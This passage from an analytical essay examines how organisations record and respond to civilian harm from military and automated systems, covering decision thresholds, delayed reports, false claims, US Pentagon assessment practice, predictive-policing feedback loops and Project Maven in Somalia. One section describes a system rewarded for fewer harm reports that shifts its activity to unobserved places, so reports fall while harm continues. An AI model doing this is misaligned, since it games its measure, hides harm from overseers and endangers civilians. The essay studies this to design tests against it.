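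Suppose preventing one harmful use justifies up to 20 checks. The check is then worthwhile if at least 1 in 20 uses, or 5 per cent, is harmful. Procedures A and B have true harm rates of 10 and 6 per cent, so both should have the check. An organisation that counted only confirmed harm would estimate A's rate at 4 per cent and B's at 4.8 per cent, and would check neither. But A would reach the 5 per cent threshold if 10 of its 160 unresolved cases were harmful.

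In the formula, harm means only the harm that the precaution prevents. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) makes this adjustment for crews who remove ice from power lines before it does damage. If the check stops half of the harmful uses, the threshold doubles to 10 per cent. A would then be at the threshold, and B would no longer need the check.

The rule also requires an accurate probability. If cases that the organisation gives a 5 per cent chance of being harmful turn out to be harmful 15 per cent of the time, it will impose the check far too late. Somebody must also decide how much weight to give the harm. A software team that quietly sets the ratio at 20 to 1 is making a moral judgement for everyone else. Manski argues that society should supply such values, while researchers establish what could be true.

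Changing a procedure has a one-off cost, so the organisation should compare it with all the harm the change would prevent. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) gives a rule of this form for replacing a forecasting model. Suppose a report suggests that a database is out of date. If the report is right, the fault will cause 10 harmful uses before the next review, costing 200 units in total. Fixing it costs 30 units, so the organisation should act if the report has more than a 15 per cent chance of being right. This threshold is far below the 51 per cent that US military assessors require before accepting a claim, because the organisation is deciding what to do next rather than establishing what happened.

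It may be better to investigate first. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a model that Pauker and colleagues published in 1980, with one threshold for testing a patient and a higher one for treating without a test. Suppose an investigation costs 10 units and always finds the truth:

| Time the investigation takes | Do nothing | Investigate first | Fix at once |
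|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 6% | 6–67% | Above 67% |
| A fifth of the period before the review | Below 8% | 8–29% | Above 29% |

With the slower investigation, a fifth of the harm happens before anyone fixes the fault. When findings take 16 months, as they did for the strikes in Yemen, there may be little time left to wait.

### Should tightening be easier than loosening?

These thresholds favour tightening restrictions in response to credible reports but loosening them only on audited evidence, because a missed harm counts 20 times as much as a needless check. An absence of reports is also poor evidence of safety when most harm goes unreported.

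Many automatic methods already tighten and loosen by different amounts. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, describe a standard rule for keeping a system's average loss close to a target:

new setting = old setting + step × (loss − target)

A higher setting is more cautious. With a target harm rate of 5 per cent, each harmful use raises the setting by 0.95 of a step and each harmless use lowers it by 0.05, so 19 harmless uses cancel out one harmful use. But if the system counts every use without a report as harmless, unreported harms also lower the setting. At A's reporting rate of 40 per cent, the rule would then hold reported harm at 5 per cent and true harm at 12.5 per cent.

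Wang and Simeone propose following a random sample of cases until their results arrive and reweighting them, so that each counts ten times if the organisation follows a tenth of its cases. For *T* uses and a longest delay of *d* uses, they show that following on the order of ln(*T*/*d*) cases at a time is enough to approach the target at the same rate as following every case. With 10,000 uses and a longest delay of 100, that is about five cases at a time instead of 101, although the formula leaves out a constant factor. The proof assumes that every followed case eventually yields a result, so auditors have to be able to settle the cases they draw.

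The table compares this remedy with two other rules for procedure A. It assumes that tightening reduces harm, that audits find the truth, and that A's reporting rate stays at 40 per cent. The last column shows how many false claims per 1,000 uses would be enough to keep restrictions tightening on a harmless procedure.

| What changes the setting | True harm rate in the long run | False claims needed |
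|---|---|---|
| All uses, with silence counted as harmless | 12.5% | More than 50 |
| Reports tighten it; only a random tenth of uses, once audited, can loosen it | 1.1% | More than 5 |
| Only the audited tenth, each counted ten times | 5% | No number is enough |

The asymmetric rule in the middle row is by far the safest for the people at risk, but it may overshoot. If further checks stop being worthwhile once harm falls to 5 per cent, holding it at 1.1 per cent wastes effort, and staff may start to evade restrictions that never seem to loosen. Restrictions can also hurt people, for instance when a slower procedure delays help. And the rule makes false claims ten times as effective.

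A better design tightens restrictions temporarily as soon as a credible report arrives, then uses the audited sample to set their long-term level. This keeps the strongest part of the asymmetric rule, which is that nobody can loosen a restriction by pointing to an absence of complaints.

Delayed reports can also lead an organisation to overcorrect. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that a system may make several more predictions before results show the effect of an update. Reports about an old procedure may likewise keep arriving after the organisation has fixed it, and each could needlessly tighten the new one. In tests on consumer complaints, where results for one day's complaints arrived on different days, the paper's method scaled each update by the share of that day's results it contained, so each day's complaints added up to one full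 step, however spread out the results were.

### Stopping false claims from disabling the system

An opponent who learns that allegations trigger restrictions can easily disable the system by filing them. Ignoring allegations would prevent this, but it would also remove most of the evidence from places that investigators cannot reach. Three limits can reduce the damage while keeping the reports.

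Restrictions based on unaudited reports should expire. Food safety law offers a partial model. Under the British version of the *General Food Law*, authorities that identify a possible danger to health may adopt provisional measures while the science is uncertain. The measures must be proportionate, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable period. They do not expire automatically, which matters here because an operator could otherwise obstruct an investigation until the restriction ran out.

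Whether the restriction ends on its expiry date should therefore depend on whether auditors had access and what they found. If they had access and found no fault, the restriction ends. If the operator kept them out, it continues. If the party making the claim kept them out, the restriction can end without an audit, but this exception should be narrow because families who report a death seldom control the roads to the site. Repeating the same allegation should not reset the expiry date.

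Burdensome restrictions should also need corroboration. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right way to combine two reports depends on whether they rest on separate evidence. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a procedure has a fault that will cause one more harm before the next review. Suppose also that a source alleges such a fault 90 per cent of the time when it exists and 20 per cent when it does not.

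| Evidence | Chance of a fault | Add a check (cost 1, threshold 5%) | Suspend (cost 5, threshold 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allegation | 2% | No | No |
| One allegation | 8% | Yes | No |
| Two, the second copied from the first | 8% | Yes | No |
| Two, from separate evidence | 29% | Yes | Yes |

A single allegation is enough to justify a check that takes little effort, so a lone witness in a closed area still has some effect. An opponent who wants a suspension has to produce separate evidence, which is harder than repeating the same claim.

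Finally, the organisation can limit how many restrictions one source can trigger. It might allow each source one unaudited restriction at a time and send further claims straight to the auditors. A strict limit would hurt honest groups that report often, such as Airwars, so it should apply only to automatic restrictions and never to the number of reports a source may file. A source could earn a larger allowance when audits support its claims, although a patient opponent could earn one too. Accounts that share the same original evidence should share one allowance, or an opponent could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

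### Making every change reversible

Findings change, as they did for the Raqqa school and the El Burr strike, so the organisation has to be able to undo what it learned from them. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) describes a method that discards any result arriving after a fixed number of rounds. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but a harm-reporting system with a 12-month cutoff would have discarded the late findings on El Burr and Al Baghdadi.

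Every label should carry the date of the use, the version of the procedure in force at that time, and the date of each decision about the use. When a decision changes, staff should add the new label and keep the old one. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* applies late results using values stored when the system made the original prediction. With similar records, an organisation can count a finding about a 2018 strike against the 2018 procedure and ask separately whether the fault still exists.

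The organisation also needs to record which reports led to each change. With a simple rule like Wang and Simeone's, staff can then correct the setting easily. If a case is reclassified from harmless to harmful, they raise the setting by exactly one step, 0.05 to undo the reduction the case caused and 0.95 for the increase it should have caused. If a report proves false, they can use the record to find the restrictions that were based on it alone. Managers may resist keeping such a record because it could be used against the organisation in court.

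A trained model is harder to correct, because its parameters mix the effects of thousands of labels. The dependable method is to return to a version saved before the wrong label entered the data and retrain from there with the corrected label. Staff should also recalculate anything that used the old label, including the reliability scores of the sources involved. Retraining for every reopened case may cost too much, so the organisation could retrain in batches and tighten a threshold by hand in the meantime.

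A named person should approve any loosening of a restriction, including the end of a temporary one. Tightening can be automatic because a mistake usually does little harm and somebody will complain about it. A mistaken loosening may produce no complaints if the people it harms cannot report. The person who approves it should not work for the team that wants the change, and should see the full range of possible harm rates, the audit results and every unresolved report behind the restriction. If that person does not answer by the deadline, someone more senior should decide. Otherwise, a missed deadline would either loosen the restriction without evidence or let a false claim keep it in place indefinitely.

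## Arranging who reports, who checks and by when

The methods described so far all depend on people to file reports, assess them and keep the files. An organisation can design those arrangements as deliberately as an update rule. The US military is a well-documented example, because Congress makes it publish its findings and outsiders have studied how it reaches them.

### Who may file

An organisation that takes reports from anyone will learn of more harm, but it will also spend more time on reports it later sets aside. Non-governmental organisations sent the coalition in Iraq and Syria 2,531 reports between 2014 and 2020. According to the Department of War's annual report on 2020, the coalition had accepted 351 of these, was still assessing 120, and had set aside the other 2,060 as duplicates or as not credible. It had accepted about one in seven of the reports it had finished assessing.

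An organisation that refuses reports from outsiders could have almost nothing to assess. US Africa Command handled six reports of civilian harm in 2025, according to the Department of War. Two came from civil society groups through the command's public web portal, four came from open sources, and none came from its own forces. US law requires the department to give the public a way to submit allegations, but Turse reports that one command had no way to receive them.

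### Who assesses, and whom they answer to

The department bars anyone who took part in an event from assessing it, but the assessors may still answer to the same commander as the unit involved. The argument for using insiders is that they have access to flight records and classified video.

In civil aviation, investigators can be independent and still see the operator's records. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) describes the international rules, known as Annex 13, that require each country to have an independent authority to investigate air accidents. A military version would need investigators with security clearances and a legal right to see the files.

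Independence also depends on who controls the budget. The Pentagon established the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023 to help commands prevent and assess harm. The Center is part of the Department of the Army, and in February 2025 the Secretary of the Army proposed eliminating it or cutting it heavily. Officials told Turse in July 2026 that its remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

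Policy officials would not let even the department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) observe a meeting of the committee that ran the 2022 action plan or use the software that tracked its progress. Just Security adds that the inspector general lost his job during the evaluation, and that his successor's past ties to the administration raised doubts about the office's independence.

The office still published a critical report in May 2026, but according to The Intercept (2026), Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of harm assessments, called it a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Bryant lost that job in the cuts, so he had a reason to be harsh, but he also knew the programme from the inside.

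### Setting deadlines

Section 1057 of the 2018 defence authorisation act requires the Secretary to report to Congress by 1 May each year on civilian casualties from the year before. The report on 2025 was three months late. The department sets no overall time limit for individual assessments, but commanders may set their own. The inspector general criticised the Joint Staff for issuing guidance without timelines.

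A deadline for closing cases can do harm, because an assessor who has too little evidence when it arrives will probably reject the report, which turns an unresolved case into a cleared one. A deadline for the next public statement is safer. Under Annex 13, investigators should publish their final report within 12 months if they can, and otherwise issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. Such a rule would have required the Pentagon to account for the eight Yemen claims that it listed as pending for 2024 and then left out of its next report.

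Deadlines for AI incidents are much shorter because they are for giving notice, which can happen long before anyone has established the cause. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act allows 15 days for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, 10 if somebody has died, and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure.

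These periods start when the company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it, so a company that avoids looking can avoid the deadline. Regulators can reduce this advantage by letting outsiders file reports too, since an outside complaint shows when the company could have known about the incident. California's law requires the state to accept reports from the public as well as from developers.

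### What to publish

Outsiders can correct an assessment only if they know what the assessors decided and why. In 2020 the coalition in Iraq and Syria published a monthly list of the reports it had assessed, with the date, place and source of each and a general reason for any rejection. But the Pentagon has not named its 15 open cases in Yemen, so a monitoring group with evidence about one of them cannot tell whether the military is already looking at that case.

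Section 1057 appears to require more than this. It calls for the date and location of every operation "confirmed, or reasonably suspected" to have caused civilian casualties. Not every allegation under review amounts to a reasonable suspicion. But the department lists only the incidents in which it has found harm more likely than not, so it can leave out an operation that it only suspects caused harm.

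Some details are reasonably withheld because describing the evidence may reveal how the military gathers intelligence. The law allows a classified annex and lets the Secretary keep the main report from the public by certifying in writing that publication would threaten national security. Any organisation could benefit from requiring a signature for each exception, because it leaves a record of who decided to withhold what.

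Even in aviation, which has an unusually strong tradition of investigation, many final reports go unpublished despite a duty to publish them, and their lessons are lost. Kolomiiets cites a working paper by associations of airlines, manufacturers and pilots on 269 commercial air accidents from 2018 to 2023. Only 57 per cent had a published final report, leaving about 116 without one. Some of the later investigations may have been unfinished, but the associations blame a shortage of capacity and uneven compliance with Annex 13.

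The intended reader also affects what gets published. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors in their filings about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared such filings with 1,901 AI incidents from public databases, sorting both into the same 24 types of risk. In half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing.

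The filings covered the type of risk in 67 per cent of system failures, but in only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to elections. This comparison was generous to the companies, because a general warning about the right type of risk counted as a match. Even when the researchers counted any mention of AI harm, 26 per cent of incidents had no match. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents.

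Companies apparently disclose the harm that is likely to cost them money. The public may not learn about other harm through new reporting laws, because reports under the EU's AI Act go to the authorities. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027.

### Protecting the people who report

Kolomiiets cites interviews in which pilots working in Greece said that fear of blame and of damage to their careers, among other things, discouraged them from reporting incidents. American aviation partly addresses these fears. Since 1976 pilots have been able to send voluntary reports to NASA, which removes the names. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Like reducing the loss from an admission in the audit calculation,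 it encourages honesty by reducing what people lose when they report their own mistakes.

The US military has tended to mix learning with discipline. McNerney and colleagues at RAND found that military investigations carry a stigma of wrongdoing, and recommended a standard operational report on civilian harm that would not require a formal investigation. People could use such a report to record what happened without first asking who was at fault. Protecting people who report can also shelter misconduct, so the protection should cover the mistakes they report but never attempts to hide mistakes.

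Staff also need protection when they criticise the reporting system itself. According to Turse, Bryant lost his post after blowing the whistle on the dismantling of the civilian-harm programme. His former colleagues could reasonably conclude that they would lose their jobs if they spoke up.

Witnesses outside the organisation face different risks, which interviewers can make worse. In November 2024 US Central Command presented its first interview with a person harmed in its operations under the new programme. The Center had advised the command on how to question people who have been through trauma and put it in touch with non-governmental organisations.

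### Keeping records that someone can reopen

Assessors could correct the finding on El Burr years later because the footage of the strike still existed. An organisation that wants to relabel old cases therefore has to keep the evidence and the reason for each rejection, as well as the verdict.

The military's records have often fallen short of this. McNerney and colleagues found that forces could not always reconstruct what had happened in an operation. Under the current procedure, a commander decides which office keeps each approved assessment, so the files can be spread across many offices.

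Official reports can also omit accepted cases. In its report on 2020, the department added 11 incidents from 2017 and 2018, with about 50 deaths, that it had "inadvertently" left out of earlier reports to Congress. The coalition had already accepted all of them.

Poor records also make it harder to share lessons. Officials told the RAND team that people involved in a harmful incident often never saw the results of the investigation. Investigators usually treated each incident separately, so a fault that had caused several incidents could go unnoticed. One command said it was not equipped to collect lessons and pass them on.

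The action plan's shared data platform was supposed to solve this. The Army stopped funding it after completing three of the five planned test versions. Users found that the platform did not yet work, so it might have missed its October 2025 opening date even with full funding. The Center has since begun looking for a stopgap among the department's existing software. A simple shared list of cases, with dates, reasons for decisions and the location of the evidence, would be a poor substitute for a working platform, but it would preserve more information than the unfinished one.

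### What became of the action plan

By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives, according to the body of the inspector general's report, or six according to its appendix. The plan already had serious problems. At least 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified staff. The steering committee didn't decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, more than two years into the plan. The department also never set minimum standards for an assessment, such as which questions to answer and which sources to check, so two commands could examine the same evidence in different ways.

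According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), the Center's staff was cut from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center to exist.

The department maintains it is complying with the law. Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary for policy, told the inspectors it had appointed the senior official the law requires and that the Center still had full-time staff. In its account of the Center's year, the department also reports that the Center trained 212 people, ran a week-long course to certify assessors, studied the lessons of the 2025 Yemen campaign and built a library of guidance. During that campaign, the Center advised Central Command on how to judge the reliability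 of local groups that reported harm.

The inspector general replied that appointing an official is not enough, because the law also makes that official responsible for uniform procedures for recording and investigating harm. Ten Democratic lawmakers said in a July 2026 letter, quoted by The Intercept, that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply.

Much of this dispute comes from how Congress wrote the law. It required a Center with certain duties but did not fix its staff or budget, so the department could cut three-quarters of the staff and still say it had a Center. A stronger law would also specify results that outsiders can check, such as the share of reports assessed within a year. In August, Rose and Allam reported that the backlash to the cuts might lead to a partial restoration (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, 2026).

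### What an AI assessor would learn from past assessments

An organisation with fewer assessors may want software to do some of their work. The Center built a prototype AI assistant that helped staff in a military exercise validate information about the civilian environment in 97 per cent less time. Turse describes the assistant as a way to accelerate assessments. But the exercise tested how quickly staff could check data about civilians in an area of operations, so the figure does not show how well an AI would judge whether a strike had killed someone.

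Suppose engineers trained an AI assessor on past decisions. It would learn to predict which reports the assessors accepted, and that can differ greatly from which reports were true. In this invented example, past assessors accepted no false reports, but they recognised only 20 per cent of the true reports about buildings, compared with 90 per cent of those about vehicles:

| Type of strike | Reports | True | Accepted | Chance of harm the AI would learn | Actual chance |
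|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a building | 100 | 60 | 12 | 12% | 60% |
| On a vehicle | 100 | 40 | 36 | 36% | 40% |

If the AI knew only the type of strike, it would rate a report about a vehicle as three times as credible as one about a building, even though the report about the building is more likely to be true. Neither rating reaches the "more likely than not" standard, so an AI that applied the standard strictly would reject all 200 reports and do more damage than the people it copied. If engineers then added those rejections to the training data, the next version would be even more sceptical.

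The usual test, agreement with past decisions, would not reveal the problem. Rejecting every report would match 152 of the 200 past decisions (76 per cent) but would be correct in only half the cases. In the real data from Iraq and Syria, an AI that rejected every report from a non-governmental organisation would have agreed with about 85 per cent of the outcomes the coalition had recorded by early 2021.

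Those outcomes are also easy to mislabel, because the published total of 2,060 combines duplicates with reports the coalition found not credible. A duplicate may describe an incident the coalition already accepted. If the engineers labelled the duplicate "no harm", the AI would learn opposite answers from two reports of the same deaths.

AI could help more safely with searching, which assessors skipped in some of the cases that Airwars matched to military files. Software could compare each allegation with every nearby strike, allow for different spellings of place names, and search old rejections for cases worth reopening. It could do this without copying past verdicts, and a person could check each match.

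An organisation that wants an AI to estimate the chance of harm should train and test it on audited cases. It should keep cases in which assessors later changed their minds, such as the Raqqa school, out of the training data, then test the AI on them using only the evidence from the first assessment. If the AI gives those cases a very low chance of harm, it has probably learned the assessors' mistakes.

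A large war could produce too many reports for anyone to assess one by one. A study that the Center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses concluded that assessors may then need to estimate harm across a whole area, and recommended using AI to analyse the data. Such an estimate can include unreported harm if the sample is sound. But it doesn't label individual strikes, so the organisation would still have to investigate some incidents to find out what went wrong.

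### Does tracking harm reduce it?

The best-known example of harm tracking is from Afghanistan, where the NATO-led force set up a cell in 2008 to track the civilian casualties it caused. By 2011 the cell had grown into a larger team that also looked for ways to prevent casualties. The United Nations mission attributed 828 civilian deaths to international and Afghan government forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. That is a 47 per cent fall in two years, while the number of American troops roughly tripled. Because the UN made its own count, a change in how NATO recorded deaths cannot explain the fall.

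It is much harder to say how much the tracking reduced civilian deaths, because there was no similar force without a tracking cell to compare. In July 2009 the force's commander, General Stanley McChrystal, restricted air strikes on homes, and that order could have reduced deaths even without the cell. Tracking may have contributed to such orders by showing commanders which kinds of operation killed civilians.

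In 2010, Luke Condra and colleagues used NATO's casualty data and found that insurgent attacks increased in areas where NATO forces had killed civilians, which gave commanders a military reason to take more care. A military study by Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis that year found that investigation reports often left out information needed for learning. McNerney and colleagues cite that finding and reached a similar one, although Lewis was also on their team. They also warn that tracking individual incidents does not mean the military is learning from them.

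The evidence from mining is stronger because, unlike the evidence from Afghanistan, it includes a comparison group. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Hans Christensen and colleagues of a law that made companies include safety records for their US mines in their financial filings. After the law, injuries at those mines fell by about 13 per cent relative to mines whose owners did not have to file. The safety records were already public, so putting them in front of investors seems to have reduced injuries. Mine owners also had a regulator that could inspect and fine them, and few armed forces have an equivalent.

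The Pentagon could have collected better evidence about its programme. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the action plan's effects, but the Pentagon did not agree. Rose and Allam report that US forces have killed hundreds of civilians since the cuts. The United States also fought much larger campaigns in that period, so the effect of the cuts cannot be judged from the number of deaths alone.

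## Testing whether harm has fallen or only the reports of it

If an organisation rewards a system for reducing reports of harm, the reports may fall without the harm falling. The system can cause this by shifting its activity to places, times or methods that few people observe.

Suppose the organisation in the running example uses procedure A 1,000 times a quarter, half in an open district where journalists can work and half in a closed one where they cannot. A causes harm in 10 per cent of uses in both districts, but the organisation confirms 38 of the 50 harmful uses in the open district and only 2 of the 50 in the closed one. If the system moves 100 uses each quarter to the district with the lower reported rate, all uses will be in the closed district after five quarters. Reported harm will then have fallen from 40 uses a quarter to 4, while true harm will still be 100. This happens whenever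 an update rule responds to reports and some places produce few of them, even if nobody intends it.

### How a system's choices shape its data

The best-known early demonstration comes from predictive policing, in which software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled it as an urn holding red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for another:

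1. Each day, draw a ball, send the police to the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back.
2. If the officers discover a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.
3. Repeat.

If police find crime on 10 per cent of visits to the red neighbourhood and 11 per cent of visits to the black one, the share of patrols sent to the black neighbourhood tends towards 100 per cent. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split is random and depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

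Ensign and colleagues also used estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. Of the patrols divided between the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded crime, the first should have received 56.7 per cent, but the model sent it all of them. Including residents' reports reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If those reports and police discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the first neighbourhood about 60 per cent of patrols, assuming residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

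Their remedy is to discard some of the crimes officers find in each neighbourhood, in proportion to how often the police visit it. If one neighbourhood gets 90 per cent of the visits, the system ignores 90 per cent of the crimes officers find there and 10 per cent of those they find in the other. This works like inverse probability weighting, and in the simulations it brought the patrols close to the correct split. The researchers warn that it may fail if reports do not follow the true crime rate.

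Predictive policing sends officers to places with a lot of recorded crime, where they record more. A system penalised for reported harm does the opposite and moves away from places where people report it. Reweighting the reports cannot fix this if nobody records harm in the places it moves to.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá and kept only the share that victims in each district report. Two forecasting models then predicted fewer hot spots in districts with low reporting, whatever the true level of crime.

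Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, ran 300-day simulations of Baltimore to compare PredPol, a commercial prediction system, with two versions of an older method that maps past crime. PredPol spread patrols most fairly across neighbourhoods in 75 per cent of scenarios, but it became less fair on that measure over time in every scenario. The mapping method with the longer memory became less fair in only 37.5 per cent. A short test could therefore favour the system that does more damage later. PredPol's bias shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards White ones when it used records of all crimes.

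*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says that in extreme cases a group can disappear from the training data, and that the effects may show only after a system has been in use for some time. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that this kind of feedback loop does not form if new training data do not depend on the system's decisions. Random audits come close to meeting this condition because the system does not affect which of its actions are checked, although auditors can only sample from actions the system took.

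### Civilian harm in Somalia after Project Maven arrived

A real case shows how hard it is to tell whether harm has changed. Project Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi, in the analysis published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the last column and the deaths per strike follow:

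| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | Up 32% |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | Up roughly 40% |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Every measure of harm went up, which supports that conclusion but does not show that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi names other factors that contributed. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

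The records also cover too few strikes to rule out a modest benefit. If Maven assisted a tenth of the 153 strikes and halved the harm from those, total harm would fall by only 5 per cent. Even the rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is weak evidence of a change in risk, because a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

The later US campaign in Iran may not provide a better comparison. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes there, which leaves hardly any strikes made without Maven to compare them with.

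### Other explanations for the rise

The increase in strikes explains much of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. But Maven is meant partly to find more targets and speed up the process, so the software may have caused some of the extra strikes. An organisation that looks only at harm per use would miss harm that a system causes by increasing the number of uses.

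The rules also changed. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The Nation reports that US forces could then attack anyone they deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. US Africa Command told The Intercept (2019) that a retired general had described its targeting standards inaccurately, but would not give details.

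The timing suggests that the rules mattered. Mail & Guardian reports that Amnesty International counted 14 US air strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, so the larger increase came in the year before Maven could have had much effect. The new rules also applied for the last nine months of Shabibi's "before" period. A cleaner comparison would start in April 2017, with the same rules on both sides, but it would include only eight months of strikes before Maven arrived.

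Better monitoring could explain part of the rise too. Airwars took over the Somalia records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in spring 2019 and spent nine months reviewing them. It added many hundreds of local sources and made other changes, which raised the estimate of civilian deaths since 2007 from 10–58 to 71–139 (Airwars (2020)). The review covered both of Shabibi's periods, but local posts from 2016 may have disappeared by then, while Airwars could follow the last months of 2019 as they happened.

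A fairly small improvement in reporting could explain the rise in recorded deaths per strike. If monitors recorded 38 per cent of all deaths before Maven arrived and half afterwards, the true number per strike would not have changed. But better reporting could explain the threefold rise in total recorded deaths only if the earlier reporting rate was less than a third of the later one.

The number of strikes is uncertain as well, and any error in it affects the calculated harm per strike. Horn Diplomat cites a United Nations analysis of 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, of which only 14 were "US supported". Airwars attributes 64 strikes to US forces over roughly the same period. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) counted 329 likely US strikes in Airwars' data and found that US Africa Command had claimed 245 of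 them.

More strikes and looser rules probably explain most of the rise in deaths, but that is no reason to think Maven made strikes safer.

### The same comparison with the official tally

Until April 2019, US Africa Command denied that its strikes in Somalia had killed any civilians. On 5 April it admitted two deaths from a strike a year earlier and blamed a "reporting error", according to PRI (2019). The verdict on Maven therefore depends on which tally someone uses, and when:

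| Tally | Deaths before Maven | Deaths after Maven | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, March 2019 | 0 | 0 so far | No harm in either period |
| Official, late April 2019 | 0 | 2 so far | Too few deaths to tell |
| Airwars | At least 25 | At least 79 | Harm rose |

A system trained on the official tally in March 2019 would have had nothing to correct, even though strikes had become far more frequent. Later findings changed the tally only slightly. TIME reported that by 2020 the command had admitted five deaths in three attacks over 13 years.

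Experts told The Intercept that the looser targeting rules could also lead the military to count more civilians as combatants. The rules could then increase actual harm while reducing the share of it that enters the official tally. In 2019 the command said that 110 strikes had killed 800 "terrorists". Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International USA told The Intercept (2019) it was implausible that none of the dead were civilians.

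Sources can disagree about whether even a single strike harmed civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* page lists a December 2018 attack near Basra, a Somali village. Amnesty investigated on the ground and reported one civilian killed and another injured, while the command said it had killed four militants and no civilians.

### The case that AI can protect civilians

A spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies Maven, told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians when wars happen, and that it helps the military win wars in a "precise" way.

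The argument for the claim is plausible. Software can check more records than analysts have time to read, and can flag outdated information about a building, as the updates made after the Minab strike are meant to do. It can also detect things people miss, as it did with the vehicle near Barisha in Syria, so it could detect a family's car approaching a target.

The early results in Somalia may also be weak evidence about current software. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent.

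But better detection protects civilians only if people use it to avoid strikes that would harm them. Software that reveals a civilian car can also reveal more targets, and the spokesperson's quoted reply contains no figures on harm. Palantir or the Pentagon could test the claim without exposing anyone to new risk. They could run the current software on the intelligence available before past strikes with audited outcomes, then count how many harmful strikes and how many harmless ones it would have flagged.

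### What the Barisha strike would have taught a system

The strike near Barisha killed two men and cost a third, Barakat, his right arm. Depending on who supplied the label, a learning system would have received one of four lessons:

| Source of the label | Label | Likely lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts checking image detections | Correct, because there was a vehicle | Detect more objects like this one |
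| The military's decision on Barakat's claim | No civilian harm | Nothing needs to change |
| The Pentagon's second review | None published | None |
| Barakat's account | Two civilians killed and one maimed | The detection contributed to serious harm |

The detection label is accurate, so a model could keep getting better at finding vehicles while contributing to more civilian deaths. Combining that label with the rejected claim would make the strike look like a complete success.

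Barakat is an interested party, but his injuries are easy to verify, and he gave a specific account of driving home from work at an olive press. If the evidence already made civilian harm very likely, a rejection by assessors who often miss true cases would barely lower that probability. A careful organisation would record the probability of harm, keep the case unresolved and link it to the software version in use. Outsiders could not have made that link at the time, because Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

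### Testing on simulated harm

An organisation can test an update rule before using it by simulating a world in which it knows the true harm:

1. Choose a true harm rate for each option and generate a large number of uses.
2. Remove, delay and falsify reports at rates measured in the real world, separately for each type of case.
3. Let the system choose an option using the reports that remain, and let that choice determine which reports it receives next.
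4. Repeat the whole simulation many times and count how often the system chooses the more harmful option.

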